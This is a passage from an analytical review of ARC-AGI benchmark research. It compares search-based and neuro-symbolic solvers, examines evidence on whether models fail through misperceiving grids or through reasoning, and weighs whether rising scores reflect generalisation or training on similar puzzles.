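A *neuro-symbolic* system combines a neural network with explicit symbols, such as a list of objects or a program. The network is meant to propose good solutions, which the symbolic part then checks strictly. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, for example, Joffe and Eliasmith (2026) express each solution as a program about objects, written in a language designed for ARC.

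#### A language model with 22 patterns

Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, give a language model a list of the objects in each grid and 22 basic patterns from which to build a rule. The system looks for patterns that recur across the demonstrations, then passes them as a hint to the model that draws the answer. It can also draw several answers and take a vote on each cell. On the public ARC-AGI-2 set, these parts contributed as follows:

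| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 15.0% |
| With voting | 17.5% |
| With hints | 20.5% |
| With hints and voting | 24.4% |

Hints helped more than voting, which suggests that narrowing the space of rules was a better use of computation than repeating the same attempt. The comparison isn't conclusive because the versions used different amounts of computation. The system is less symbolic than it sounds because there is often no complete program to run, and the language model has to turn the hint into a grid itself.

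These results seem to conflict with Land's finding that hints did harm. One possible reason is that Das and colleagues checked their hints for agreement across the demonstrations. Another is that their model was much weaker, so hints could improve its results more and would displace fewer good ideas that it would have produced without them. Land's finding comes from informal tests during development, so the results from Das and colleagues are better evidence on hints, at least with a weak model.

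Most of the remaining failures involved several stages of reasoning about relations, or ways of grouping objects that the 22 patterns didn't cover. A short list of patterns keeps the search small but limits which combinations the system can find.

Das and colleagues then combined their system with ARC Lang Solver, a refinement loop that writes its rules in English. The two scored 24.4% and 26.6% separately and 30.8% together, so each must have solved some puzzles the other missed.

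#### AlexNot

AlexNot, a system Case and Danger built without a neural network, uses *evolutionary search*. It keeps a collection of programs, makes small changes to them, and retains the versions that do best. It favours programs that describe the data compactly, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and space guide the search.

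A search that keeps partly correct programs should suit combined rules better than one that accepts only perfect programs. A program with one of two rules right leaves fewer errors than a program with neither, so the search can keep it and add the other rule later. The search will work poorly when a correct first step doesn't make the grid look closer to the answer.

The program AlexNot takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Adding it to NVARC's neural system raised the leaderboard score from about 27.6% to 31.53%, a gain of about five puzzles out of 120. If AlexNot alone solves the same share of these puzzles as it did of the public set (13.33%), it probably solved about 16, most of which NVARC had already solved.

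The scores of these systems come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little:

| System | Source of candidates | Score | Set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Evolutionary program search | 13.3% | public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | Networks with test-time training | 24.0% | private | $0.20 |
| Das and colleagues | Language model with 22 patterns | 24.4% | public | — |
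| Poetiq | Refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | semi-private | $30.57 |
| Land | Three language models and judges | 72.9% | semi-private | $38.99 |

### Does outside search still help the best models?

Land expected his system's advantage to shrink as models improved, and it did within months. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.7% at medium effort for $2.39, almost matching Land's result at about a sixteenth of the cost. GPT-6.2 has since reached 95.8%, so outside search could solve only about five more semi-private puzzles.

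Running Land's system with the newest models would show whether it can solve those five. The system would help if the models sometimes find the right answer without submitting it, but not if they all make the same wrong assumption, as they did with the reversed legend.

Outside search is probably more useful for the small models that competition entrants have to use. The Duck, which won ARC Prize's interim prize for ARC-AGI-3, already has its small model write and run code.

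It is also hard to say what a model does "alone". A company could run the model several times behind its public interface and return only the best answer. Even if it doesn't, reinforcement learning may have taught the model to propose and reject rules in its chain of thought. Models may now do some of the search that Land arranged from outside, but we can't determine how much from the scores.

### Does a rule found by search count as generalisation?

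When brute-force search solves a new puzzle, the system as a whole has generalised, but much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote its operations. In Land's system, by contrast, the models proposed the rules, and Land supplied no solutions to the semi-private puzzles. Its success on those puzzles is therefore generalisation by the models and the procedure together, and attributing all of it to any one model would be misleading.

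The number of candidates a model needs to produce the right rule is more informative than whether it produces the rule at all. A model whose first two guesses include the right rule has narrowed the possibilities well. If the rule appears only once in a thousand attempts, the model can produce it, but success depends mostly on the method that selects it from the candidates.

Search and test-time training do not necessarily make the model better at the next puzzle. Land's system starts from scratch on each puzzle, and a test-time-trained network usually discards what it has learned. A person who solves one puzzle with a colour key, however, will probably look for a key in the next one.

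Chollet argues that success means little without a limit on resources. As Case and Danger put it, brute force with no intelligence could solve any task given unlimited resources. This isn't quite true of ARC, because even an unlimited search would have to choose among the rules that fit the demonstrations. The argument is otherwise sound, and it is a good reason to report the cost of the o3 preview's 1,024 attempts alongside its score.

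One reply is that people also search. Case and Danger treat search as the basis of problem-solving in general, with intuition narrowing the options. If they are right, using search can't disqualify a machine. But people seem to need far less of it. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle took 2.3 minutes. On the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the o3 preview at its high setting wrote 57 million tokens per puzzle, which would take a person about four months to read without a break.

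Chollet's definition of efficiency also accounts for built-in knowledge, so a system that searches cheaply isn't necessarily efficient in his sense. AlexNot is thousands of times cheaper than NVARC, but its designers built in some of its knowledge by hand.

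## Do models fail to see the grid or fail to find the rule?

Some researchers think models have lagged behind people on ARC-style tasks more because they misread the grids than because they reason poorly. If a model can't pick out the objects in a grid, it can't infer a rule about them, so search and long chains of thought can't help much.

Perception errors could matter especially when several rules apply at once. In the invented puzzle about outlines, only two of the six demonstration shapes have one hole. If a model counts two holes in one of them, the correct colour rule no longer fits the demonstrations, and a model that checks the rule against all of them will reject it. To solve the puzzle, a model needs the outline colour and the number of holes for all eight shapes, or 16 facts. A model that reads each fact correctly 95% of the time gets all 16 right in only 44% of attempts.

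### Pictures and rows of numbers

A model can be given a grid as a picture or as text, usually rows of digits that stand for colours. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARC Prize uses digits in all its evaluations. The models' official ARC-AGI-2 scores are therefore based on text input.

Text gives the exact colour of every cell as a number but turns the grid into one long line. Neighbours in a row stay next to each other, but in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it end up 30 numbers apart. When the grid is given as an image, the model divides it into small patches and records where each one lies, so columns stay intact. But when the patches don't line up with the cells, the model can lose or misplace a single cell.

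In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) compared four text formats and five image sizes on five public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They asked models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe a grid without solving the puzzle. One puzzle, 13e47133, requires drawing spirals from single coloured cells. When the text had spaces between the digits, the model located all five isolated cells. Without spaces, it put the green one a column too far to the right. A model that starts a spiral in the wrong column fails the puzzle even if it has worked out the rule for drawing spirals.

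Models also described irregular regions of this grid as plain rectangles. Giving them both text and pictures made their finished grids noticeably closer to the correct ones than text alone did. Five puzzles are too few to tell how often such misreadings decide the result on the whole benchmark.

### Describing the pictures first

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, make the boldest claim for perception. They tested models on pictures in two ways:

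- In the one-stage test, the model sees all the pictures in a puzzle and answers.
- In the two-stage test, the model first describes each picture in words without seeing the others. It then receives the pictures and the descriptions together and answers.

They used three datasets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler transformations. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, then classifies new ones. In ACRE, it sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what new combinations will do. They tested GPT-4o on the first two datasets and LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, on ACRE.

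Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC tasks, 50 ACRE tasks and 100 Bongard-LOGO tasks. They attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. In the table, arrows point from the one-stage result to the two-stage result.

| Dataset | Success rate | Perception failures in sample | Reasoning failures in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 8.1% → 20.1% | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 |
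| Bongard-LOGO | 62.0% → 73.0% | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 |
| ACRE | 22.0% → 34.5% | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of failures stem from perception. Their counts for the one-stage test give 103 out of 120, or 86%.

These figures classify each failure by its first error, and correcting that error may not be enough to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception failures, but reasoning failures rose by eight, so the total fell by only seven. The model still failed to solve roughly half of the puzzles it could now see properly.

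#### Could the descriptions give away the rule?

The model describes each picture on its own, so a description can't state what changes between an input and its output. This is a sensible precaution, but the descriptions could still help in ways other than improving perception. The prompts direct the model to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Puzzle designers build their rules from the same features, so the prompts also narrow the rules to consider. The model also writes more before it answers, and writing out steps had greatly improved GPT-4o's card sorting. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better perception, which their design doesn't quite justify. They could check by having the model write an equally long description that lists only the colour of each cell.

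Another of their results is harder to dismiss. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5% on ACRE when it used its own descriptions and 82.5% when it used GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it did the whole task itself. LLaVA did the final reasoning both times, so better descriptions must account for most of its improvement. However, ACRE has only three possible answers, and LLaVA never had to draw a grid.

#### From these datasets to ARC-AGI-2

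None of the three datasets is ARC-AGI-2, and neither GPT-4o nor LLaVA-1.5 is a reasoning model. A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues use pictures. They justify this by saying that most frontier models are tested on these benchmarks as vision models, but Beger and colleagues report that nearly all ARC evaluations use text.

GPT-4o is also particularly bad at reading grids. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), it recognised the size of small ARC grids from pictures only about half the time and copied none of them correctly into digits. A model that receives the digits directly can't make that copying mistake. It may make others, since people find a puzzle much harder when it's shown as rows of numbers, but the two-stage experiment doesn't measure those.

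### Right grids from wrong rules, and the reverse

Beger and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same puzzles as text and as pictures. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-style tasks built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each model had one attempt at each task and returned a rule in plain English along with its output grid.

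The team then graded the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captures the idea behind the puzzle, an *unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. Four graders independently judged a sample of 192 rules and agreed about 85% of the time on average.

The next table covers runs at medium reasoning effort where models could also write and run Python code. The rule figures for text are calculated from the shares the team published.

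| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Given the tasks as text, o3 solved slightly more of them than people, who saw them as pictures and scored 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The 7% figure is uncertain because the graders couldn't classify another 19% of people's rules.

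Many of the unintended rules treat the digits as quantities. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the numerical value of their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude collected the rarest values and chose the second smallest number. This happened to give the right answer, so the benchmark would count it as a success.

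In one task with a contextual rule, the solver has to draw a cyan line at the top of the grid or on the right, depending on whether the coloured shapes run horizontally or vertically. o3 overlooked the direction of the shapes and based its choice on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Because only two outputs are plausible, a solver that uses the wrong cue still gets about half of such tasks right.

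With pictures, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, about four times as often in Gemini's case. The team saw signs of misperception in 49% of o3's picture tasks and 77% of Gemini's, typically a grid of the wrong size, an object slightly out of place or one colour mistaken for another.

Judged by accuracy alone, o3 would seem better than people at abstraction with text and nearly incapable of it with pictures. But when the tasks switched from text to pictures, o3's share of correct grids fell by 46 points, while its share of intended rules fell by only 17. Claude and Gemini lost more of their ability to find the rule than o3 did, so poor perception seems to have impaired both how they found the rule and how they produced the grid.

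The effect of giving o3 Python is further evidence that its trouble with pictures is perceptual. At medium effort, Python raised o3's accuracy on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2% but did not improve its accuracy on text. The models often used Python to run image-processing software, which can measure a grid they have trouble seeing. More reasoning effort without Python didn't improve accuracy on pictures.

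#### How far to trust the stated rules

The team checked whether the models stated one rule and used another, and found that the stated rule matched the output grid in over 90% of cases, even when both were wrong. However, when the models repeated 48 of the tasks three times, they gave the same type of rule on all three runs only about 55% of the time. A model that uses a shortcut on one run may therefore still be able to find the intended rule.

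Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is also imperfect, because the people saw pictures and might have used number tricks too if they had seen rows of digits instead.

### Finding the rule and applying it

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) separated finding a rule from applying it on ARC-AGI-1. A model first saw the demonstrations as text or as pictures and wrote down a rule. The same model then applied the rule, again working from text or pictures. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

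| Model | Rule from text, applied to text | Rule from pictures, applied to text | Rule from pictures, applied to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Pictures improved rule-finding by 3 to 3.5 points but made models much worse at applying the rule. o4-mini scored 20.5 points lower with pictures, even though it had the same rule to follow, because it often confused a cell with its neighbours.

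These results fit well with those from ConceptARC, and they weaken the idea that models fail on text mainly because they can't see shapes in rows of digits. If that were the main reason, pictures should have helped them find many more rules. Pictures might still have helped that much if the models had been better at reading them.

A network designed for images can do considerably better. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each puzzle as turning one picture into another. Its network learned only from ARC data, used test-time training on each new puzzle, and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. This is good evidence that solvers don't need language for these puzzles. It is weaker evidence about why language models fail, because the training taught the network about ARC's transformations as well as how to see its grids.

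### Larger grids and different symbols

The blogger anokas argues in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that models have trouble perceiving large grids. o3 did worse on ARC-AGI-1 tasks with larger grids, but grid size didn't affect how hard people found the tasks. If human results are a fair guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs, larger puzzles don't need more of it, and something else must have caused o3's errors.

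That something could be perception or the work of writing out the answer. A 10 × 10 output has 100 cells and a 30 × 30 output has 900. A model that writes each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, would get 90% of the small grids entirely right and 41% of the large ones. ConceptARC offers some support for the second explanation. With grids given as text, o3 beat people by 19 points on counting tasks, which often need only a short row as the answer. But it trailed them by 42 points on tasks where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else.

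Models also read larger grids less accurately, even when there is no rule to find. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) includes a test in which models say which quarter of a text grid contains an X, and their accuracy falls as the grid grows. Removing the spaces between the dots helped, because the model could then read long runs of dots as single tokens. In Wen and colleagues' spiral puzzle, however, only the format without spaces led to a mistake. Merging identical dots makes an X stand out, but merging digits that stand for different colours may hide where one cell ends and the next begins. Probably no single format is best for every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, Land tried nine text formats and settled on comma-separated values.

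The most direct test of encoding on ARC-AGI-2 comes from a preliminary experiment by Beger and colleagues. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2 attempted the public tasks twice in each form at medium effort:

| Public set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
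| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-5.2 solved about a third fewer tasks on ARC-AGI-2 (a drop of about nine) and a sixth fewer on ARC-AGI-1. A solver that had abstracted away from the encoding would find both forms equally difficult. Beger and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 has become too accustomed to digits through training on ARC tasks. The symbols may also be harder to read because several have meanings in computer code and the model may split them into tokens differently. But GPT-5.2 failed more than three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks even with digits, so the choice of symbols explains only a small part of its failures.

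### Tests from 2026

General models still had difficulty with pictures of plain grids in 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested models on images of fifteen 15 × 15 grids, drawn either with dots and hash signs or with black and white squares. Claude Opus scored 29.6% on the squares, using a measure that penalises both missed cells and false ones. Adding gridlines raised the score only to 32.6%, so the lack of visible borders between squares wasn't the only problem. The study argues that models rely on recognising text when they reason about such pictures.

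*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) extends the perception argument to the games of ARC-AGI-3, where it claims that perception matters more than planning. It compares eight ways of presenting the same game screens. In all eight, a program first recovers the exact 64 × 64 grid and groups its cells into objects. This makes the comparison fair, but the program does much of the work of identifying what is on the screen, so the experiment can't show how well a model would do that alone.

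GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that perception isn't the main limit in these games, at least for the strongest models. It scored almost perfectly once the harness preserved its reasoning and summarised its history, so it must have been able to read the games well enough.

Neither study repeats the two-stage test on ARC-AGI-2. The closest evidence comes from Land's system, where very few test grids had a correct answer from pictures but not text, or the reverse. For the models of late 2025, the format of a puzzle seldom determined whether they could solve it.

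### Which failures can perception explain?

Misreading the grid can easily explain why a model with the right rules still draws the wrong output. Simultaneous rules make this more likely, because the model has to read more features correctly and one mistake ruins the output. Misreading can also hide a contextual rule. A cue that appears in only two or three demonstrations is easy to miss, and a single misread colour can make it look unreliable. The evidence for both effects is strong when models receive the grids as pictures, but much weaker when they receive them as text, the format used for the official scores.

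Misreading the grid doesn't explain shortcuts that depend on reading it accurately. A model has to measure the shapes correctly to conclude that the largest one goes left, and Gemini had to read every colour to sort objects by colour number. Misreading also doesn't explain why every candidate in Land's system applied the reversed legend in the usual direction. And models have broken interacting rules in River Crossing and in chains of legal exceptions, neither of which involved a grid.

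How to classify other cases depends on what counts as perception. Wang and colleagues define it as recognising meaningful objects, which takes much more than reading colours correctly. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle 0934a4d8, the solver fills a hole in a mosaic. Wen and colleagues explain that most of the mosaic follows ordinary mirror symmetry, but a diamond-shaped area also has a rotational symmetry, and the hole in the test grid lies inside it. The region therefore determines which rule applies. A model could copy every cell of the mosaic correctly without noticing the diamond.

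Noticing the diamond is most of what it takes to find the rule, so missing it could count as a failure of perception or of reasoning. If perception includes this step, the claim that models fail at perception rather than reasoning is much weaker. A narrower definition of perception would be easier to test. Researchers could ask a model to copy each grid and list its connected shapes before solving the puzzle, then count how often it fails on the puzzles it has read correctly.

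## Did later models learn to generalise or learn the test?

The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 3% to over 95% in about eighteen months. Models may have become better at finding several rules and combining them, or developers may have trained them on so many similar puzzles that the combinations in the test were no longer new. A high score is consistent with both explanations. Testing models on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle would help distinguish them, because only a model that has learned to combine rules should still do well.

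### Leaked answers, practice and coverage

Critics often call any such help "contamination", but the word covers several things.

*Leaked answers* means that the model has trained on the test puzzles and their solutions. The public ARC-AGI-2 tasks come with their answers, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can generalise. The semi-private tasks are safer because companies receive them without the answers. To train a model on the solutions, someone would have to keep the puzzles and solve them. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges "some risk of leakage" for these tasks but doesn't claim that it has happened.

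If models had simply memorised the public answers, they would do much worse on the semi-private tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, reports an average gap of 10.8% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.0% on ARC-AGI-2. However, few systems have published scores on both sets, and the comparison can't show whether the semi-private tasks themselves leaked.

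*Practice on the format* is milder. The model has learned that rows of digits stand for coloured grids, and that the puzzles tend to involve objects, symmetry and holes. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 solved about a third fewer ARC-AGI-2 tasks when symbols replaced the digits, which gives some idea of how much this practice helps. But having practised the transformations would help a model whichever symbols were used, so the experiment doesn't measure all the benefit of practice.

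*Coverage* is the hardest to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could produce it:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically, which is easy for grids.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

If a model trained on millions of such puzzles, most combinations in the test would resemble something in its training data. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer doesn't need to see the test to train the model on similar puzzles.

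Gangloff and Hůla's results suggest that the coverage doesn't have to be complete, since their small network had trouble with new combinations mainly when particular pairs had never appeared together in training. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by covering the pairs, without generating every larger combination.

### Gemini's colours

ARC Prize (2025) argued in its review of that year's competition that something like this was already helping models on both versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence is a line of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described a target as "Green (3)" and a pattern as "Magenta (6)".

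ARC Prize's prompt contains digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. ARC assigns green to 3 and magenta to 6. Randomly matching ARC's ten colours to the ten digits would get both right only once in 90 attempts, so Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC material.

This is strong evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence that its training covered the tasks themselves. ARC has been public since 2019, and a model could learn the colour key from a program that displays the puzzles without practising one. ARC Prize doesn't say how often Gemini used the key. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that it can't measure how much the exposure helped. Neither account includes a response from Google.

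Gemini 3's mistakes suggest that it wasn't trained heavily on ARC puzzles. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), a summary of an interview with ARC Prize's co-founder, the model roughly doubled the previous best score on ARC-AGI-2 but made obvious mistakes on dozens of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A developer training a model on generated ARC puzzles would presumably have covered the older, easier kind first. But the account is second-hand, and a model can also make careless mistakes on familiar puzzles.

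### Higher scores from the same weights

Some of the improvement came without any further training. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% inside Poetiq's refinement loop, at nearly forty times the cost per task. The loop didn't change the model's weights, so the additional 23 points came from making better use of what the model already knew, not from training on new practice puzzles.

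ARC Prize thinks this still depends on training, because a refinement loop works only if the model knows enough about the domain. That may be true, but it makes the exposure theory less specific, because "knowledge" then covers both knowing what symmetry is and having practised thousands of symmetry puzzles. Only that kind of practice casts doubt on the score.

The strongest form of the theory faces a further difficulty. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, dense coverage could greatly reduce or even remove the need to adapt to each puzzle while solving it. But the same report says that in March 2026 language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without such adaptation, which includes reasoning at length. At that point, at least, the puzzles weren't familiar enough for models to answer them on sight.

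ARC Prize believes that models now depend on having practised the reasoning for a kind of task, whereas earlier models depended on having seen the task itself. A model that relies on practised reasoning would still need to write out its steps, so the benefit of longer reasoning doesn't refute this view.

In one published example, Gemini 3 Pro solved the ARC-AGI-1 task 4cd1b7b2 with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Ninety-six tokens leave little room for testing rival rules, so Gemini 3 Pro may have recognised the type of puzzle, or the puzzle may simply be easy.

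### Adding more puzzles to an open model

Outsiders can't retrain Gemini without its ARC data, but they can add ARC data to an open model's training. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) did this in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, using the four-billion-weight language model behind NVARC's winning 2025 system. NVARC had already trained the model on 3.26 million samples made mostly from synthetic puzzles.

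The researchers wrote a generator that produced 12,000 rules, each a short program. The generator accepted a rule only if it behaved differently from every earlier one on a fixed set of test grids. It accepted a puzzle only if the examples ruled out the most similar competing rules and 12 simple shortcuts, such as swapping two colours or copying a demonstration. This kind of check could have caught "the largest shape goes left" in the invented puzzle about outlines.

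They then trained the model further and ran it on the semi-private tasks under the contest's limits:

| Further training | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| 1,920 records of real ARC tasks | 31.72% |
| The real tasks and 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.61% |

The real tasks raised the score by 2.76 points, or about three puzzles, though scores for the same configuration typically varied by about two points between runs. Adding almost 96,000 synthetic puzzles removed the gain.

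The synthetic puzzles should have helped if covering more rules were enough, but they don't look much like ARC. A typical input grid has 750 cells, compared with 361 in the public evaluation set, and the output has the same shape as the input in only 10% of cases, compared with 70%. Every synthetic input also has a colour key in its border. The result may mean that practice has to resemble the test closely, which would favour the exposure reading. It may also mean that a model already trained on millions of synthetic samples would gain little from more.

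NVARC's practice on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles helped it win, but the quantity of practice alone clearly doesn't determine the score. This complicates Vahdati and colleagues' argument that NVARC's need for so many puzzles confirms that reasoning is bound to knowledge.

#### Training a reasoning model on its own solutions

Nguyen and Trinh also ran a small version of the loop that ARC Prize fears. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, solve ARC tasks, then trained it on 1,036 of its chains of thought that reached the right answer.

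The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the rise to changes in how the system used its twelve hours, such as giving every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second. The untrained model had already scored 42.4% when ARC Prize tested it without the time limit, so the practice added little, if anything, to what the model could do with enough time.

The experiment used only a thousand examples from a single round, far fewer than the millions ARC Prize has in mind. It still shows that a capable reasoning model won't necessarily improve much with a modest amount of ARC practice. It can't show how Qwen reached its original 42.4%, since the model's earlier training may have included similar puzzles.

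The 189 runs in this project also used the same 120 hidden tasks. Choosing the best configurations by their scores on those tasks fits a system slightly to them, even if nobody sees the tasks, so results on the private set would be more reliable. Those results weren't yet available when the paper appeared.

### Networks that know only ARC

Some networks have trained on nothing but ARC puzzles, so what they have seen is much easier to establish. *ARC Prize 2025* describes two of them:

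| Network | Number of weights | Training material | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | only the puzzle being solved | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC puzzles and altered copies | 45% | 8% |

CompressARC starts each puzzle from random weights, without training on any others, and looks for the most compact description of the puzzle's grids. It scored 4%, slightly more than any of the reasoning models scored in May 2025. The scores come from different sets of puzzles and differ by only about one puzzle, but a solver evidently didn't need familiarity with ARC to match the frontier models of that time.

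Training on other puzzles improved the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, but it still solved only 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models must therefore have something it lacks, whether general reasoning, broader knowledge or much more training.

#### What happens without the puzzle's label

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, looked at how a published version of this network gets its answers. Each puzzle has an identifier, and the network learns a set of numbers to go with it. The team ran the 400 public evaluation tasks with the right identifiers, with one blank identifier for all of them, and with random ones:

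| Identifier | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Correct | 40% |
| Blank | 0% |
| Random | 0% |

This isn't evidence of leaked answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues say that the network hadn't memorised the solutions to the evaluation puzzles. They suggest that the identifier works as a key for retrieving a small program specific to each puzzle, which the rest of the network then runs, but they haven't looked inside the network to check.

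The identifier is useful only if the network has trained on that puzzle's demonstrations. ARC's rules allow this, since the demonstrations are there to learn from. An input grid doesn't reveal its rule, so a network that gets the identifier instead of the demonstrations is bound to fail if the identifier is removed.

The result limits what we can conclude from the 40%. The network can learn a new rule by adjusting its weights, but unlike a person or a reasoning model, it can't work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot.

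The network's success also does not seem to depend on long deliberation, since it already solved 38.25% of the puzzles after its first round of revision. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle mattered more. Without voting, a single attempt solved only 29.25%.

### The drop from one version to the next

Another way to look for generalisation is to compare the same system's scores on both versions of the benchmark. The puzzles have the same format, so a system that has learned to solve only simple ones should do much worse on the newer version.

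In a survey, Vahdati and colleagues found that most of the single frontier models they compared scored 40–63% lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and competition winners scored 70–77% lower. These percentages are relative to the ARC-AGI-1 score, so GPT-5.2 Pro's fall from 90.5% to 54.2% counts as a 40% loss, although it is 36 percentage points. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that program search, neural networks and mixtures of the two share a fundamental weakness in combining rules, because all three did worse on ARC-AGI-2.

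The 77% drop for competition winners is MindsAI's. It seems to compare the team's score of 55.5% in 2024 with its 12.6% in 2025, but the team changed its methods in between. Testing the same system on both versions of the benchmark could show a larger drop. The ARChitects' 2024 system, which was tested on both, lost about 96% of its score.

#### From 1.3 steps to 2.7

The survey attributes the drop to the number of operations in a solution, which it says rose from an average of 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1 to 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. Its main text gives no method for counting them, and the count depends on what one treats as a single operation. For example, cropping a grid to a frame could count as one operation or as three (finding the frame, measuring it and copying its contents).

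Even if the numbers are right, the extra steps alone don't explain much of the drop in scores. Suppose a system has the same chance of success at every step. If it solves 90.5% of puzzles with 1.3 steps, it should solve about 81% of puzzles with 2.7 steps, far more than GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2%. Either steps become harder when they occur together, or ARC-AGI-2 is harder in other ways.

Vahdati and colleagues call the extra steps the only systematic difference between the versions of ARC-AGI, and so rule out the possibility that later models learned the test. But ARC-AGI-2 also differs in other ways, including grid size.

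The survey also says that people show no such drop, but its own figures don't support this. It gives the average person's score as 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a relative drop of 21%. The two scores come from different groups of people and the 60% is poorly documented, so they can't establish the size of the human drop.

#### What newer scores do to the conclusion

The survey covers results up to February 2026, and its latest entries undermine its conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 26% and Gemini 3 Deep Think only 12%. The table adds three later models. Its last column uses the rough calculation from earlier to give the loss expected if each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were four unrelated ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

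| Model | Relative loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 40% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 85% |

The best models have closed the gap, which we would not expect if no current approach could overcome the weakness. Smaller models still lose most of their score, but the loss is about as large as we would expect from their mistakes on ARC-AGI-1.

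In the top two rows, GPT-5.2 Pro and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.6 lost more than expected, so ARC-AGI-2 may have been difficult for them in some particular way that later models overcame. The later models may have become better at combining rules, but there was also more time to train them on material in the style of ARC-AGI-2, whose public tasks appeared in March 2025. The table fits both explanations equally well.

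Vahdati and colleagues recognise this problem. They say that the gains may come mostly from massive synthetic data, which outsiders can't check.

### Does a new format settle it?

ARC-AGI-3 should be a better test, because practice at completing grids doesn't teach a model to explore a game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it without its private reasoning carried forward, which is some evidence of a more general improvement.

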